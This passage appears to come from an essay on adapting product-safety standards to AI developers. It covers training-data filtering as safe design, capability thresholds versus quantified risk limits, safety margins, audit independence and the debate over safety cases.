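One conflict concerns the order in which product safety standards rank safety measures, with inherently safe design first, then protective devices, then warnings. For a language model, the closest equivalent to safe design is removing dangerous material from the training data. Early evidence suggests that this can keep a model from learning complex subjects such as parts of science, but works less well against simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Developers therefore can't assume that safe design is the most effective measure, and have to check for each danger.

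Limits on acceptable risk need adapting too. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly set thresholds for capabilities instead. A capability threshold can be a useful warning, but it doesn't account for who might use the model, what defenses exist or how much harm would follow, so crossing it doesn't translate directly into a level of risk.

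Other gaps cannot be excused on the grounds that the model is general-purpose. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin because tests may understate what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often omit this margin. Standards also call for independent review, but studies of early AI audits found that the developer often chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block publication. A company could give up those powers even if its model is general-purpose.

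Some of the labels are debatable. The review labels the failure to consider foreseeable misuse as poor implementation, but it also calls the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, so a company that wanted to improve would need better methods as well as more effort.

Safety cases are another example. Ziosi and colleagues classify them as conflicting with established frameworks, because safety cases were designed for mature technology and may create false confidence when risks are numerous or poorly understood. Feakins and colleagues think the main problem is that AI researchers have not applied the method properly. Each is right about part of the work. Developers can already keep a hazard log, record their decisions during training and name the person who accepts the remaining risk, but nobody yet knows how to show that the log contains every serious hazard of a model whose uses and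 abilities are still being discovered.
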